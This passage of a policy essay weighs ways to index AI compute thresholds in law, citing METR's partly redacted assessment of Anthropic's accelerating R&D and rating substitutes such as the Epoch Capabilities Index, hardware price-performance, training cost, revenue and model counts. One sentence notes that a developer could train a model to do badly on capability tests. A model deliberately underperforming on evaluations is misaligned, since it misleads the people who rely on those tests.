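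METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress. An index would need those estimates, which are secret because they are commercially valuable.

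The published conclusion is that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. It shows a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4.

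Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that unreleased internal models rule this out. A statistic based on public releases would therefore have shown only part of the change, or shown it months later.

Training compute did not grow faster, so most of the speed-up presumably came from greater efficiency. Cotra reasons that because efficiency is only one of the two sources of progress, it would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the total rate. If an 8-month halving time fell to a third of that, three years of indexing would lower a 10^26 FLOP threshold to 8.6 × 10^21 instead of 4.4 × 10^24. This assumes the faster rate lasts and applies to the whole industry, and neither is certain. Even so, a rate estimated from the models of 2012 to 2023 could quickly go out of date.

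Full access would not remove the need for judgment. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

Anthropic already uses a rate of progress as a threshold in its safety policy. As Cotra summarizes it, the threshold is met when progress reaches, or is expected to reach, twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works with METR's assessors but had not seen the redacted evidence, thought it already had. On November 10 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section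 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. These judgments differ by only a few months, but a law using such a threshold would need a specific date on which a duty begins.

A government could require developers to hand over the data in confidence, and it could then publish only a total, as statistical agencies do with companies' prices and wages. This would solve much of the access problem. But there are only a few leading developers, so each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn a good deal about the others.

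### Five substitutes

Other indexes would be easier to publish, but each measures something different. The table gives rough ratings on the seven tests.

| Index | Definition | Publisher | Method | Revisions | Lag | Manipulation | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Algorithmic progress | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
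| Epoch Capabilities Index | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Hardware price-performance | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Training cost | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Developer revenue | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Count of models above a cutoff | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |

**The Epoch Capabilities Index.** This index applies the method of Ho and colleagues (2025) to continuously updated data. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and then finds the values that best predict the scores:

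predicted score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is a curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the answers right. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models. It required no data on how much computation any of them used, which makes it much more reliable.

But the usual indexing formula cannot use this index, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. If the best model rose from 100 to 114 points, the formula would give a 14 percent increase, but on the shifted scale the same improvement, from 200 to 214, would give 7 percent. A law could use the change in points instead, but converting points into FLOP requires knowing how much computation it takes to reach a given score, which is the problem the index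 was supposed to avoid.

A law could also replace the FLOP threshold with a threshold score on capability tests. That would track capability more closely, but nobody can test a model before training it, and a developer could train a model to do badly on those tests. Heim and Koessler consider such evaluations too difficult, and too easy to circumvent, to serve as a first filter.

The scores can change after publication. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter listed it at 169. New test results or a new fit of the equation could explain the difference. According to a September analysis by Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, three points equal about two and a half months of progress.

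An index of hardware price-performance, or how much computation a dollar buys, would have good data to draw on, since chipmakers publish specifications and many chips have a market price. The people compiling it would still have to choose a number format, because a chip performs more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. The old export rules for computers had a similar problem.

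An index of hardware efficiency would be far less relevant than a measure of algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware lets more developers afford to train a model with a given amount of computation, but doesn't change what that model can do. They suspect that the AI Act's reference to hardware efficiency may reflect a misunderstanding.

This index would also raise the threshold instead of lowering it. Gundlach and colleagues take Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, to mean a 32-fold improvement over ten years, or a doubling every two years. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would rise to 2.8 × 10^26 after three years, 64 times what it would be if indexed to an 8-month halving time.

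**Training cost.** Companies know what they spend, and auditors can check it. But the figure depends on whether a company counts only the final training run or also includes failed runs, salaries and data, and on whether it uses its own chips or rents them at a market price. A cost threshold would track which developers can bear a regulatory burden, but it would stop tracking capability, as SB 1047's cost test would have.

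**Developer revenue.** Revenue is the most reliable figure here, at least for companies that publish audited accounts. However, companies can count sales through partners in full or count only their own share. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The annualized rate for 2026 was eightfold when he wrote.

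If the 2026 rate held, a compute threshold indexed to revenue would have risen about 120-fold in those three years (3.2 × 4.7 × 8), for example from 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. Revenue growth accelerated partly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total, while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Revenue depends on customers and competition, and a dangerous model that anyone can download for free may earn nothing.

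**A count of models above a cutoff.** A law could raise its threshold whenever more than, say, 20 models exceeded it, or set it each year at the computation of the 20th-largest model. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, and legislators would find it easy to understand. But the law would cover the same number of models even if all of them became dangerous, or none did.

The count is also sensitive to small errors. Many developers don't disclose training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Suppose 20 models are estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and five of those estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^26. Lowering every estimate by 20 percent would reduce the count to 15 without any action by developers. Counts based on capability scores have the same weakness. For example, GPT-6 Astra would have been below a cutoff of 168 points in September 2026 and above it in November.

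### A rough index against a fixed number

Even given these faults, a fixed threshold meant to keep covering the same capability would be accurate only if algorithmic progress were zero, which almost no estimate supports.

The table compares a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP with one that halves every 8 months, after three years.

| True halving time | Correct threshold | Error of the fixed number | Error of the 8-month index |
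|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 | 147 times too high | 6.5 times too high |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 23 times too high | None |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 times too high | 3.8 times too low |

The index is closer than the fixed number in every row. More generally, its proportional error is smaller whenever the true halving time is less than 16 months, twice the assumed 8 months. Most estimates meet that condition, including the slower ones from 2025. The fixed number would do better if the relevant comparison were with ordinary transformers, where Gundlach and colleagues find no progress in their example, or with very small training budgets.

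A cautious legislature could choose a slower rate. With an assumed halving time of 14 months, the threshold would fall by about 45 percent a year. If the true halving time were 8 months, the threshold would be 3.8 times too high after three years, compared with 23 times for a threshold that never changed. Heim and Koessler give another reason for going slowly, which is that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because society may become better at handling models of a given capability.

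At that point the law would contain a schedule of falling thresholds instead of an index. Nobody could manipulate, revise or fail to publish the schedule, but it also could not respond to new information. An annual doubling would have suited computer exports in the 1990s but failed badly afterwards, and METR's findings suggest that AI progress can change pace within a year.

The two kinds of error also affect different people. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new methods help developers with large budgets more than those with small budgets, so a threshold lowered to match the leaders' progress could cover small developers whose models are not yet dangerous. Those developers would at least know that the law covered them and could ask for an exemption, as the EU already allows. If the threshold is too high, a regulator may never learn that a dangerous model exists, much as the antitrust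 agencies stopped hearing about most small mergers after 2001.
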